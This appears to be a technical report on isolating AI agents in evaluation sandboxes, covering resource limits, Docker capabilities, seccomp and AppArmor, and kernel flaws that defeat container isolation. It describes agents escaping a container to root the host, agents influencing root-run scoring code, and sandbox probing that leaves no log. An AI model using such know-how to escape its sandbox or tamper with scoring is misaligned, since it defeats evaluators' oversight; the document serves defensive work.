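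In the worst case, a container caused 200 times as much processor use as its limit allowed. In some tests, neighbouring containers lost 95 percent of their computing or disk performance. In one of the much milder cases, a container limited to one core kept about three cores busy, counting the kernel's and Docker's own work. The researchers also used the delays to pass signals between containers on different cores, at 2 bits per second with a 2 percent error rate.

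These figures come from programs written to cause trouble, and the tests used Docker 18.06, which predates Docker's support for version 2 of control groups. Version 2 charges many delayed disk writes to the group responsible, so the exact numbers may not hold on a current host. But the cause is part of how Linux works. The kernel does much of its work in its own threads, which belong to the root group, and any process they start begins there too. System services such as the logger have their own groups. Work done in response to hardware events may go uncharged, or be charged to whichever process happened to be running.

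Gao and colleagues doubted that one repair could fix everything. Counting each piece of kernel work against the container that caused it would take a lot of development and slow the kernel down. It is also not always clear which work should count. If the host logs a container's crash for the host's own purposes, there is a fair case for not counting that work against the container. They suggested limiting the rate of some operations instead. For trials, control groups therefore deal well with scripts that use too many resources by accident, but less well with code intended to disrupt neighbouring containers.

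### Limits and benchmark scores

A limit that keeps the host safe can also change whether an agent solves its task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measures this effect. The company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, didn't match the public leaderboard. Up to 6 percent of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The benchmark recommends an amount of processor time and memory for each task. Anthropic's system killed any container that exceeded it even for a moment, while the leaderboard's provider tolerated short excesses.

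Anthropic then ran the benchmark in six configurations, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limits, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear difference (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

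Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mostly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, success rose faster than errors fell, because the agents could use approaches that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large collection of data-science packages. Under tight limits, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and are unaffected. The limit therefore affects which approaches succeed on the benchmark, and can change how the models rank.

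The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a software repair benchmark with lighter tasks. Over 227 problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points.

Chance alone produces differences of this size. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on a version of SWE-bench and found that a score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. An evaluator can average out chance by repeating the runs, but the effect of a memory limit remains if every run has the same limit. In a test for a dangerous ability, the limit may make the model look weaker than it is, which can lead evaluators to underestimate the danger.

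Limits on processor time matter mainly because they make runs take longer. In the example above, a build that keeps two cores fully busy for 60 minutes takes 75 minutes at 1.6 cores, and may miss its deadline only because the evaluator ran 40 sandboxes instead of 30. The slowdown can be worse than this calculation suggests. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) found in *Mind the Gap* that the performance of containers sharing a host could fall by up to a factor of five despite processor reservations, and they did not think competition between neighbouring containers was the root cause.

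Time limits strongly affect benchmark scores. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a 20-point gap between harnesses running GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench, which a longer time limit closed. With GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues also repaired 28 of the benchmark's tasks for version 2.1. Of those, 29 percent had environment problems, typically too little memory, disk space or time. Where a limit was too low, they aimed for at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and its tests need.

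Anthropic recommends setting two numbers for each task, a guaranteed amount and a higher limit at which the system kills the container, so that scores at the two are statistically indistinguishable. Having two numbers also helps with planning a host, since forty guarantees of 6 GiB fit into 256 GiB, while the limits can be higher to absorb short bursts. Until evaluators publish these settings, Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences of less than 3 points.

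Evaluators should also check that limits are enforced. The containers in *AOS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents manage changing workloads, had a quota of 400,000 microseconds of CPU time per 100,000-microsecond period, or four cores. Nothing enforced their recorded memory limit of 8 GiB, and some readings exceeded it. On an ordinary Docker host, two files in each container's control group show whether limits took effect. `memory.events` counts the processes killed for lack of memory, and `cpu.stat` counts the periods in which the kernel paused the group. If the harness saves both files after each trial, readers can tell whether a solution failed or was killed.

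### Virtual machines on a shared host

A sandbox with a separate kernel still needs control groups, because its virtual machine typically runs on the host as one more process that uses memory and processor time. This is why Firecracker, a program for running very small virtual machines, comes with a launcher that can put each one in control groups. Much of the uncounted kernel work described above happens instead in the virtual machine's own kernel and uses the virtual machine's own processor time.

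When METR's Hawk runs a sandbox in a Kata virtual machine, the host places that machine in a control group with a memory limit. The limit covers both the machine's memory and the host's cache for its disk. When the agent writes heavily to disk, the cache grows and can push the total over the limit, even if the programs inside have not used more memory than the machine has. The host's kernel then kills the whole virtual machine, and the trial ends with an error. In a container, the same pressure would often have killed only one of the agent's processes. METR advises giving such a sandbox more memory than it uses, or writing less to disk at once.

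Hawk's other type of virtual machine, which runs on Amazon's Nitro hypervisor, has a fixed size. A sandbox gets exactly the processor time and memory specified in its task and cannot exceed them even briefly. This makes overcommitment impossible, but a tight specification recreates the strictest condition in Anthropic's experiment. The disk is also fixed, at 10 GiB unless the task specifies another size. An agent that fills it gets a "no space left" error without filling the host's disk.

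## Capabilities, seccomp and AppArmor: what a process may ask the kernel to do

Docker uses capabilities, seccomp and AppArmor to limit what a process may ask the kernel to do. Namespaces and control groups don't limit this. With only those in place, a root process with its own process numbers and a tight memory limit could still ask the kernel to set the machine's clock, load new kernel code or restart the host.

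Capabilities divide root's authority into separate powers, and the kernel checks whether the process making a request holds the one the operation needs. A seccomp filter applies rules to the system call's number and its simple numeric arguments. An AppArmor profile sets rules for named files and kinds of operation. Some Linux distributions instead use SELinux, which works with labels rather than names. An operation goes ahead only if every check that applies to it allows it.

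### Root's powers, one by one

Linux has about 40 capabilities. When a process tries to set the clock, for example, the kernel checks for `CAP_SYS_TIME` rather than user ID 0. Docker drops all capabilities except those on a short list. Red Hat names 14 on that list, and Datadog gives the same number.

| Area | Capabilities kept | What they allow |
|---|---|---|
| Files | `CHOWN`, `DAC_OVERRIDE`, `FOWNER`, `FSETID` | Changing a file's owner, and ignoring most file permissions |
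| Identity | `SETUID`, `SETGID`, `SETPCAP`, `SETFCAP` | Switching to other users and groups, and adjusting which capabilities processes and program files carry |
| Processes | `KILL` | Sending signals to any user's processes |
| Network | `NET_BIND_SERVICE`, `NET_RAW` | Using ports below 1024, and building network packets by hand |
| Other | `SYS_CHROOT`, `MKNOD`, `AUDIT_WRITE` | Changing a process's root directory, creating device files, and writing to the audit log |

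These powers apply only to what the process can reach. `KILL`, for example, doesn't extend beyond the container's PID namespace. `DAC_OVERRIDE` is more dangerous if an operator shares a host directory with the container, because without user ID remapping, the container's root user can then read every file in that directory, regardless of file permissions.

Docker says the list can be short because the host handles the tasks for which a server needs root, such as managing hardware, configuring networks and running scheduled jobs. Docker's security guide also lists raw network access, creating device files and changing file owners as powers a container can do without, yet the default list keeps all three. `NET_RAW` can let an agent forge packets on a network it shares with other containers. `MKNOD` is less serious, because a separate list limits which devices a container can open. Docker advises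 operators to remove every capability their programs don't need, and warns that the defaults "may provide incomplete isolation".

Code in the container cannot regain dropped capabilities by running another program, because each process has a bounding set that limits the capabilities it can gain that way. Red Hat notes that this limit holds even for set-user-ID programs. An evaluator can read the bounding set on the host in `/proc/<number>/status`, where each capability is one bit of a hexadecimal number. Docker's 14 capabilities appear as `00000000a80425fb`. A process that runs as an ordinary user in the container has the same bounding set but normally holds no capabilities.

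### A list of permitted calls

A seccomp filter is a small program that the kernel runs at the start of every system call. It receives the call's number, the processor architecture and the arguments as plain numbers, and returns an action, such as allowing the call or making it fail with an error. runc installs the filter before it starts the container's program. Every process in the container inherits the filter, and none can remove it.

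Docker's default seccomp filter is an allowlist, so any system call added in a future version of Linux stays blocked until someone permits it. Docker's documentation puts the number of blocked calls at around 44 out of more than 300, but the same page lists 55 significant ones, including some that are obsolete and some that are blocked only with certain arguments.

Many of the blocked calls affect things that have no namespace, such as the clock and the kernel's keyring, a store for passwords and encryption keys. Others load code into the kernel or replace the running kernel. `acct` and `quotactl` could let a container switch off its own resource limits or usage records, while `unshare`, `setns` and some forms of `clone` create or join namespaces. Docker blocks `open_by_handle_at` because it was used in an old container breakout, and io_uring, a fast interface for reading and writing, because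 flaws in it have also allowed escapes.

Most of these calls also need a capability that the container lacks. Restarting the machine, for example, requires `CAP_SYS_BOOT`, so the kernel would refuse the call even without the filter. The filter matters most where there is no such capability check. A process needs no capability to request a new user namespace or use io_uring, so where the host permits these operations, the seccomp filter blocks them in a default container.

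The filter also depends on which capabilities the operator grants. A Docker profile can limit a rule to containers with a certain capability, kernel version or processor architecture, according to the code documentation on pkg.go.dev. In 2022, Moby, the open-source project behind Docker, changed the default profile to permit two calls used for system tracing: `bpf` in containers with `CAP_BPF`, and `perf_event_open` in containers with `CAP_PERFMON`. An operator who adds one of these capabilities for a tracing tool therefore relaxes both the capability check and the seccomp filter. This lets the tool work, but it means the two mechanisms are not independent safeguards against careless configuration.

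### Rules about names and labels

AppArmor is part of the kernel and adds its own rules to the ordinary permission checks. An administrator normally writes a profile, loads it and attaches it to a program. Docker generates and loads a profile named `docker-default` for containers, and uses it unless the operator chooses another. This profile does not cover the Docker daemon.

`docker-default` is permissive. An older copy in Google's source archives begins by allowing network use, capabilities, file access and unmounting in general. The denials come afterwards. According to the copy of the template that Google keeps, a container may not:

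- write to files directly under `/proc`, or to most of the kernel settings in `/proc/sys`;
- open `/proc/sysrq-trigger`, through which root can crash or restart the machine, or `/proc/kcore`, which presents the kernel's memory as a file;
- mount any file system;
- write to most of `/sys`.

In an example from Google Cloud's *Securing containers with AppArmor*, a root shell in a container tries to read `/proc/sysrq-trigger` and gets "Permission denied". Root owns the file, so ordinary file permissions would not have stopped the shell.

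AppArmor checks a file access after the kernel has resolved the path, so a symbolic link with a harmless name doesn't get around a rule. A new mount could get around one by making a protected file appear under a different path, which is one reason to deny mounting in the same profile.

The protection exists only on hosts that run AppArmor, as Datadog notes. If an evaluator moves a container from an Ubuntu laptop to a server without AppArmor, the same command starts the container without this protection. A loaded profile can also be in "complain" mode, where AppArmor logs violations but allows them. Running `aa-status` on the host lists the profiles and their modes.

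All containers under `docker-default` have the same rules, so AppArmor does little to separate one trial from another. SELinux can separate them better. It labels every process and file and compares the two labels when a process opens a file. The machines in METR's cluster give each container's label its own set of categories. If a process in one container reaches another container's files, the kernel can still refuse to open them, even if both containers run as root. Docker's user ID remapping doesn't provide this protection.

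### No new privileges

A process that isn't root can normally gain root's powers by running a set-user-ID program that belongs to root, such as `sudo`, if the program lets it. The kernel's `no_new_privs` flag prevents this. After a process sets the flag, the kernel ignores set-user-ID bits and any capabilities attached to program files whenever that process starts a program. Its children inherit the flag, and no process can turn it off.

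Docker leaves the switch off by default, and `--security-opt no-new-privileges` turns it on. In Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, the corresponding setting is `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false`.

The switch doesn't remove any privileges from a process that is already root. It is useful when the agent runs as an ordinary user with no capabilities, because a badly written set-user-ID program in the image could otherwise give the agent some or all of the 14. It doesn't help if the agent exploits a kernel flaw to change its user ID directly. It also breaks `sudo`, which the agent is meant to use in some task images.

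### One request to mount a file system

If an agent running as root in a default Docker container on an Ubuntu server tries to mount an empty in-memory file system on `/mnt`, the request fails with "permission denied". Docker uses this request as an example. The container's limited capabilities, its seccomp filter and its AppArmor profile would each block the mount on their own.

The seccomp filter checks a `mount` call first. It doesn't allow `mount` in a container without `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, so the call fails before any of the kernel's mounting code runs. If the filter were off, AppArmor would refuse the request under the rule `deny mount`. If AppArmor were off too, the kernel would check whether the process has `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` in the user namespace that owns the container's mounts. It doesn't, so the request would still fail.

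The table gives the outcome on the same server when an operator changes the settings.

| Container settings | Seccomp filter | AppArmor | Capability check | Mount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker's defaults | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Fails |
| `seccomp=unconfined` | Off | Refuses | Refuses | Fails |
| `apparmor=unconfined` | Refuses | Off | Refuses | Fails |
| `--cap-add SYS_ADMIN` | Allows | Refuses | Allows | Fails |
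| `--cap-add SYS_ADMIN` and `apparmor=unconfined` | Allows | Off | Allows | Succeeds |
| `--privileged` | Off | Off | Allows | Succeeds |

Adding `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` removes two of the three refusals, because Docker's seccomp filter also permits `mount` for containers that have this capability. Then only AppArmor blocks the mount, and on a server without AppArmor or SELinux the mount succeeds.

The capability check alone also gives less protection than it appears to. If the seccomp filter is off and the host has no AppArmor, a process may be able to regain `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` in its own user namespace and mount certain kinds of file system there.

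A process that tries to mount one of the host's disks, rather than an in-memory file system, must also get past the container's list of permitted devices. Only the seccomp filter and the capability check block unmounting, because `docker-default` allows it.

None of the three refusals leaves a log entry by default. AppArmor logs operations that a profile doesn't permit, but not those that it explicitly denies, unless the rule enables logging. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent tested its sandbox therefore can't rely on the host's log. The harness's transcript shows an explicit `mount` command, but not what a script or compiled program tried.

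### Allowed calls and hidden arguments

A filter doesn't make the system calls it allows safe. Programs need several hundred system calls to do ordinary work, and each one runs kernel code that may contain a flaw. Docker has to allow `socket`, for instance, because it creates the endpoint for a network connection. One of its arguments selects a protocol family, and one family gives access to the kernel's cryptographic functions instead of a network. A flaw in that code, CVE-2026-31431, let a process raise its privileges inside a container. Docker now blocks `socket` for that family, but it added the rule only after someone had found the flaw.

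Docker could write this rule because the protocol family is a plain number. Many other arguments are pointers, which are addresses in the program's memory where the data is stored. When a program opens a file, the seccomp filter receives the address of the file's name but cannot read the name, so it can't permit one file and forbid another. It also can't permit in-memory mounts and forbid disks, because the file system type is passed as a pointer to text.

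Some older processor architectures have a call named `socketcall`, which takes a pointer to the arguments for `socket`. A program could use it to request the forbidden protocol family without the filter detecting this, so Docker blocks `socketcall` completely. io_uring creates a similar gap. A program writes its requests into memory it shares with the kernel, and the kernel carries them out without a separate system call for each one, so the filter never runs on them.

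Even if the seccomp filter could follow pointers, another thread of the same program could change the data after the filter read it and before the kernel used it. AppArmor avoids this race because it checks the file that the kernel has actually found, as part of the operation itself.

### Strict profiles and working programs

Docker describes its default filter as "moderately protective while providing wide application compatibility", and uses the same words for `docker-default`. A stricter profile is easy to write when the program is known in advance. Docker's example profile for the web server nginx forbids writing to most standard directories, including `/home` and `/tmp`, running `top` or the shells `sh` and `dash`, and using the raw network access that `ping` needs. A web server needs none of this, but an agent that writes and runs its own commands could hardly work under these rules.

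Evaluators don't know in advance which programs an agent will choose, so moderate restrictions also cause problems. In METR's most restricted sandboxes, which combine such filters with a separate kernel, the Chromium browser won't start unless someone disables its internal sandbox. A debugger can attach only to programs it started, and a few databases and language runtimes can't use io_uring.

When a security profile blocks an operation, the agent usually sees only a message such as "Operation not permitted". It may find another approach, waste its remaining turns or give up, so its score partly depends on the profile. Evaluators can find tasks that the restrictions make impossible by running each task's reference solution under the same restrictions beforehand, but an agent that takes a different approach may still be blocked.

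### What "privileged" and "unconfined" remove

Docker's `--privileged` option turns off most of these restrictions. According to Docker, it gives the container every capability and access to all the host's devices, and disables the default seccomp filter, the AppArmor profile and the SELinux label. It also makes `/sys` and the control-group files writable. The container keeps its namespaces, but they offer little protection against a process with these powers. Docker warns that such a container "is not a securely sandboxed process" and can take control of the host.

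The option exists for special cases such as running Docker inside a container, which a software task might require. Docker recommends adding individual capabilities instead. The option is less dangerous in rootless mode because, according to Red Hat, the container's processes never get more privilege than the user who started them, but that user's files remain exposed.

Setting `apparmor=unconfined` removes only the AppArmor profile, and `seccomp=unconfined` removes only the seccomp filter. Neither changes the container's capabilities. People often set `seccomp=unconfined` to get a debugger working and then forget about it. Docker demonstrates the effect of this setting with a command that creates a user namespace and becomes root in it, which the default filter would have blocked.

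METR's platform, Hawk, blocks privileged containers, unconfined seccomp settings and custom seccomp profiles in every sandbox, so the people who write tasks can't choose them. The cluster enforces these rules, so they apply even if a task's code bypasses Hawk and requests a container directly from Kubernetes.

### METR's settings

Hawk has two isolation levels, standard and strict. Strict also controls the network and normally moves the sandbox to a separate kernel. Each level's settings for the mechanisms in this section are as follows.

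| Setting | Standard | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Usual user | Root | Root |
| Capabilities | The runtime's default set, without `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` | All dropped, then six returned to root |
| Gaining privileges through programs | Permitted | Blocked |
| Seccomp filter | The runtime's default | The runtime's default |
| Container's own files | Writable | Writable |

The six capabilities are `SETUID`, `SETGID`, `CHOWN`, `DAC_OVERRIDE`, `FOWNER` and `KILL`. They let root install packages, switch to another user and manage that user's files and processes. Root loses eight of Docker's 14 capabilities, including `NET_RAW` and `MKNOD`, and the bounding set shrinks from `a80425fb` to `eb`. On one type of virtual machine, Hawk also gives back `NET_BIND_SERVICE`, because root needs it there to use ports below 1024.

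An agent holds all six capabilities whenever its tools run as root, which they do if the image uses root and the task names no other user. METR notes that scoring code may also run as root in the sandbox, and that an agent able to influence this code can use its privileges. If the task switches the agent to an ordinary user, the agent holds none of the six and can't regain them by running a program.

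Strict leaves out two common precautions, running as a non-root user and making the container's root file system read-only, because most tasks are not built for them. An evaluator can request either, but an unprepared task then fails on every attempt. Under the non-root setting, Kubernetes won't start an image that runs as root. With a read-only file system, even installing a Python package fails unless the task provides writable directories for temporary files and for the agent's work. Hawk's standard installation lacks the storage these directories need, so the read-only option doesn't work there until an operator adds that storage.

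Running the whole container without root also lets the agent read Inspect's tools. Inspect normally installs them in the sandbox as root, in a directory that an ordinary user can't read, but without root it installs them as the agent's own user. This matters only if an evaluation depends on hiding the tools.

Narasimha (2026) makes the opposite choice in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a design for agents that manage computer clusters. Its sandbox runs generated code as a non-root user, with a read-only file system and no capabilities. The paper reports no measurements of attacks stopped or programs broken. An operations team can make this choice more easily than METR because it can build one image for all its generated scripts, whereas METR has to run many tasks that other people wrote.

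If a task can support only one of the two optional precautions, a non-root user is a better choice than a read-only file system. Running as a non-root user takes six capabilities from the agent and gives it less access to anything it reaches outside the container. A read-only file system mainly protects the container's contents, which Hawk destroys after each attempt anyway.

### Landlock: a program that restricts itself

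Only an administrator can load an AppArmor profile. Landlock, in Linux since 2021, lets a program restrict itself without root. The program creates a set of rules, such as permission to read files under `/usr` and write files under one working directory. It then sets `no_new_privs` and asks the kernel to apply the rules. From then on, the rules apply to the program and every process it starts. These processes can add restrictions but never remove them.

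Sandlock, the sandbox for agents' commands that starts in about 6 milliseconds, uses Landlock to enforce rules that its user can set in advance. These rules cover paths, TCP ports and some communication with processes outside the sandbox. A seccomp filter blocks calls that Landlock doesn't cover. According to Wang and Zheng, Sandlock won't start on kernels older than Linux 6.12, where it would have to enforce a weaker policy.

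Some decisions depend on what the program does while it runs, such as which internet address it contacts. For these, the filter pauses the call and notifies a supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox. The address is in the program's memory, so another thread could change it after the supervisor checks it. Sandlock's supervisor therefore copies the address once, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself. The program's original call never continues, so changing the original address later has no effect.

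When a user's policy inspects a command's arguments, Sandlock first freezes every process and thread that could alter them. Wang and Zheng don't treat this inspection as a security boundary, because hostile code can rename a forbidden tool or write its own version. They use it to detect when a task enters a new stage, so that Sandlock can, for example, withdraw network access once a program has installed its packages.

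The overhead depends on which part of Sandlock handles the work. Wang and Zheng tested Redis, a database that handles many small requests, on a six-core workstation. It completed 75,200 write requests per second with Sandlock and 75,500 without a sandbox, which is within the normal variation between runs. Docker reached about 76 percent of the unsandboxed speed. When the supervisor had to handle each network message, the median time for a small message and its reply rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, while Docker took 19. The extra 35 microseconds hardly matter for a one-second call to a language model, but a program that exchanges millions of small messages would slow down noticeably.

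The evidence that Sandlock confines programs is thinner. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as reading a forbidden file or connecting to a forbidden address, and all ten behaved as the policy required. These checks show that the rules work against ordinary requests, but not whether they hold against code that searches for a flaw. Sandlock's memory and process limits depend on the supervisor intercepting calls, and Wang and Zheng consider control groups stronger against a program that tries to exhaust the machine's resources. For hostile code from several users on one machine, they recommend a small virtual machine instead.

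## The shared kernel: why these restrictions can fail together

A default Docker container refuses a request to mount a file system for three separate reasons, so an operator who switches one check off by mistake still has two left. A flaw in the kernel can defeat all three together, because the same kernel carries them out. The case for giving a sandbox its own kernel has four premises:

1. All the containers on a host share one kernel.
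2. That kernel enforces every restriction on them.
3. The kernel has exploitable flaws that code can reach through the system calls a container permits.
4. Code in a sandbox can find such a flaw, or reuse one that somebody else has found.

If all four are true, one flaw can void every restriction on every container on the host. The first two follow from the definition of a container. The other two depend on how many flaws Linux has and what AI models can do with them, and the evidence on both changed a lot during 2026.

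### From one flaw to all the restrictions

The kernel keeps in its own memory a record of every process. The record contains the process's user ID and capabilities and points to its namespaces, control group and seccomp filter. The kernel consults this record when it decides whether to grant a request. Programs can't normally write to the kernel's memory, but some flaws let them, such as kernel code that keeps using memory after releasing it. An attacker who can change the right parts of that memory can give a process root's user ID, every capability and the host's namespaces. The kernel still runs its checks, but it runs them on false data and approves requests it should refuse.

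Many flaws give an attacker less than this. Some only crash the machine, which ends every trial on it but doesn't give the attacker control. Others let an attacker read data from memory without changing anything, or change only one kind of data.

Adding more rules does not help if they depend on the same kernel. Red Hat (2026) ran one coding agent in three set-ups: OpenShell, which applies a network policy to an ordinary runc container; a Kata virtual machine; and both together. Red Hat explains that OpenShell catches attempts to send data out but can't stop kernel exploits, while the virtual machine isolates kernel exploits but doesn't filter network traffic.

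### Does Linux have enough reachable flaws?

The strongest evidence that Linux has many exploitable flaws comes from OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026). OpenAI ran an unreleased cyber security model in a pipeline of agents. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026), the agents first picked out security-relevant kernel code that users with few privileges can reach. They found 2,308 possible flaws and reproduced 1,724 of them within 30 hours. They then tried to write a working exploit for each confirmed flaw and drafted patches, which human researchers reviewed before sending them to the kernel's maintainers.

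The agents produced 1,169 working exploits. After removing variants of the same flaw, OpenAI counted 948 distinct exploits that let an ordinary user become root, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026). The run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 each, including spending on unsuccessful candidates.

OpenAI's target was a standard Linux distribution with its protections switched on. Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, names two of these protections, KASLR and SMEP. KASLR loads the kernel at an unpredictable place in memory, and SMEP stops the kernel from executing code that belongs to an ordinary program. Both are meant to make it hard to turn a memory error into control of the machine.

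An earlier OpenAI run, in July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, exploited 166 distinct flaws for $513,690, or about $3,090 each. Kernel developers then had three months to fix flaws before the October run found 948, more than five times as many. The increase therefore probably reflects a stronger model and a larger budget rather than a worse kernel, and the kernel probably has more flaws than these 948.

For two reasons, the 948 ways an ordinary user can gain root on Linux are not a count of the ways an agent can escape a hardened container, meaning one with strict and correct settings.

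A container can reach less of the kernel than an ordinary user can. On a standard distribution, an ordinary user can make system calls that Docker's seccomp filter blocks, and on some distributions can also create a user namespace and use the kernel code it makes reachable. A flaw in any of that code counts towards the 948 even if no default container can trigger it.

A process can become root in a container without escaping it. It may still have its own namespaces, a reduced set of capabilities and a filter on its system calls. If the kernel flaw gives the attacker control over the kernel's memory, they can usually remove these restrictions too, but this takes additional work, and some flaws don't give that much control.

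The share of the 948 that would work from inside a default container is therefore unknown, but it would have to be very small to make the premise false. An agent needs only one way out, and if the share were 1 percent, it would have nine or ten.

### Can code in a sandbox find or reuse one?

Discovering a new flaw from inside a trial is harder than OpenAI's result suggests. OpenAI's pipeline had a specialised model, a budget of more than a million dollars and a supply of virtual machines it could crash freely. An agent in a container has to attack the kernel its own trial runs on, so a failed attempt can crash the host, end the trial and alert the evaluators. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), an account by the security company Trail of Bits of an attack on a virtual machine, describes an agent that worked for hours on an exploit. The researcher's main job was to restart the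 host by hand whenever its kernel froze.

Reusing a known flaw takes less skill, because the agent starts from a description or even a finished exploit. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) tested an intermediate case, in which agents know the flaw but have to build the attack. Its benchmark has 45 tasks based on 40 publicly known flaws in Linux and Windows. In each task, the agent has to gain one specific kind of control over the kernel, and an automatic check of the kernel's state determines whether it succeeded. The three coding agents it tested often reached the flaw and crashed the system but failed to turn the crash into the required control.

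This result, from September 2026, is compatible with OpenAI's from October, because general coding agents can fail often on an assigned flaw while a specialised system that can choose from thousands of candidates succeeds hundreds of times. A trial of an ordinary coding agent is closer to the benchmark, and an evaluation of the strongest cyber models is closer to the pipeline.

AI agents have already exploited a published kernel flaw outside a benchmark. In July 2026, as SecurityWeek reported, agents in one of OpenAI's own environments used such a flaw to act outside a container and become root on its host. At least some models can therefore do this on some hosts. How often they succeed depends mainly on the model, its budget and how long known flaws stay unpatched.

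### Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and the shared page cache

Two disclosures in the spring of 2026 showed how an attacker can get from one container to another without first taking over the whole kernel. Both involve the page cache, where the kernel keeps copies of files in memory. Containers created from the same image normally share those copies.

A container normally gets its own copy of a shared file before changing it. A flaw of this class lets a process alter the shared cached copy directly, even if it only has permission to read the file. The kernel doesn't treat the change as a write, so it makes no separate copy. Any process that then reads the file gets the altered version, even from another container.

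Most of a container's restrictions can work exactly as designed and still not prevent this.

| Protection | Why it does or doesn't help |
|---|---|
| Mount namespace | Doesn't help: it separates paths, and both containers have a legitimate path to the file |
| Read-only file system | Doesn't help: it refuses ordinary writes, and the flaw doesn't need one |
| User ID remapping | Doesn't help: permission to read the file is enough |
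| AppArmor profile | Doesn't help if it lets the program read the file and use the flawed code |
| Seccomp filter | Helps if it blocks the system call that leads to the flawed code |
| Separate kernel | Helps: each kernel has its own page cache |

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) is the flaw in the kernel's cryptographic functions that led Docker to block one protocol family. Its discoverer disclosed it on 29 April 2026. According to the University of Toronto's notice to its administrators, *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026), the flaw had been in Linux since version 4.14, from 2017, and Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori found it using AI-assisted analysis. Stanescu (2026), in *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability*, lists every Ubuntu release before 26.04 as affected and gives its severity as 7.8 out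 of 10.

A Red Hat engineer tried Copy Fail from a container on OpenShift, the company's version of Kubernetes, found the flaw exploitable, and warned customers that "your default controls probably aren't stopping it" (Red Hat, 2026). The Ubuntu security notice *USN-8393-1*, as copied in the OSV database (2026), is more cautious about containers, stating that a local attacker could use Copy Fail to gain privileges "or possibly escape a container".

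Dirty Frag followed eight days later, on 7 May. Ubuntu's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* describes two flaws, one in the modules for IPsec, which encrypts network traffic, and one in the modules for RxRPC, a protocol used by a distributed file system. Both flaws affected all Ubuntu releases. A Red Hat advisory carried by the security centre CIRCL describes a flaw in the same IPsec code. An attacker with few privileges can use that flaw to write into the cached copies of read-only files. Docker's new rule against the cryptographic protocol family doesn't cover any of this code.

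Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-002 Cryptographic Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026) rates Copy Fail "Important", one step below "Critical", although the company hurried out the fixes. The bulletin describes an attacker who already has a local account. Getting that account is the hard part on many servers, but a sandbox gives its agent the equivalent of one at the start of every trial. Such flaws are therefore more urgent for evaluators than the rating suggests.

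The damage can also be hard to notice. In *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why*, Srnka (2026) points out that the change exists only in memory, so an examination of the disk finds the original file. Srnka is head of engineering at E2B, which sells sandboxes in small virtual machines and has a commercial interest in the comparison with containers, but the point follows from how the cache works. Deleting a container and starting a new one from the same image may therefore not give evaluators a clean start, because the next trial can read the altered file until the kernel drops it from memory or the host restarts. If the file were part of a test suite, an earlier agent's change could make a later agent pass or fail.

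### What filters and patches can do

A filter protects a container from a flaw, known or unknown, if it blocks every route to the flawed code. Limits on which devices the container can open can do the same. In 2026 the Chinese technology company Tencent reported a kernel flaw, about nine years old, that lets a local user become root. On four of the five distributions it tested, ordinary users could reach the flaw only because the system let everyone open a particular device. A default Docker container can't open that device because it isn't on the short list of devices the container is allowed to use.

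Docker added its rule against Copy Fail only after someone had found the flaw, which shows the limit of this defence. Removing code before anyone finds a flaw in it is safer. E2B builds its own kernels for its sandboxes and had never included the cryptographic module behind Copy Fail, because agents don't need it. The operator of a container host can similarly disable unneeded modules, which is also how Ubuntu first protected its users from Copy Fail. But the host has to keep every module that any of its containers or its own services uses.

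Patches close known flaws completely, and maintainers are fixing more flaws than ever. According to figures from Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of Linux's main maintainers, the number of catalogued flaws fixed in each kernel release has risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000, largely because AI systems find so many (TechSpot, 2026). The count includes minor flaws that nobody could use to gain control. If developers fix flaws faster than they introduce new ones, AI-driven discovery will eventually make Linux safer.

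There is a delay between finding a flaw and fixing it. Ten days after OpenAI's October run began, kernel developers had merged fixes for 61 of the 948 flaws and were preparing fixes for 43 more. Another 299 flaws were under public discussion. An agent with internet access, or a person helping it, can read such a discussion before a fix exists.

A second gap is the time between a fix's release and when it takes effect on the host. Linux distributors maintain several versions of the kernel and don't update all of them on the same day. Ubuntu's notice listing Copy Fail for one of its specialised cloud kernels appeared on 4 June, 36 days after that flaw was disclosed. GCVE's *usn-8497-1* (2026), which lists Dirty Frag for the low-latency kernels, appeared on 2 July, 56 days after Dirty Frag was disclosed. Most kernel updates also take effect only when the machine restarts. If an evaluator restarts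 hosts every 30 days to avoid interrupting long trials, these fixes will be delayed by another 15 days on average.

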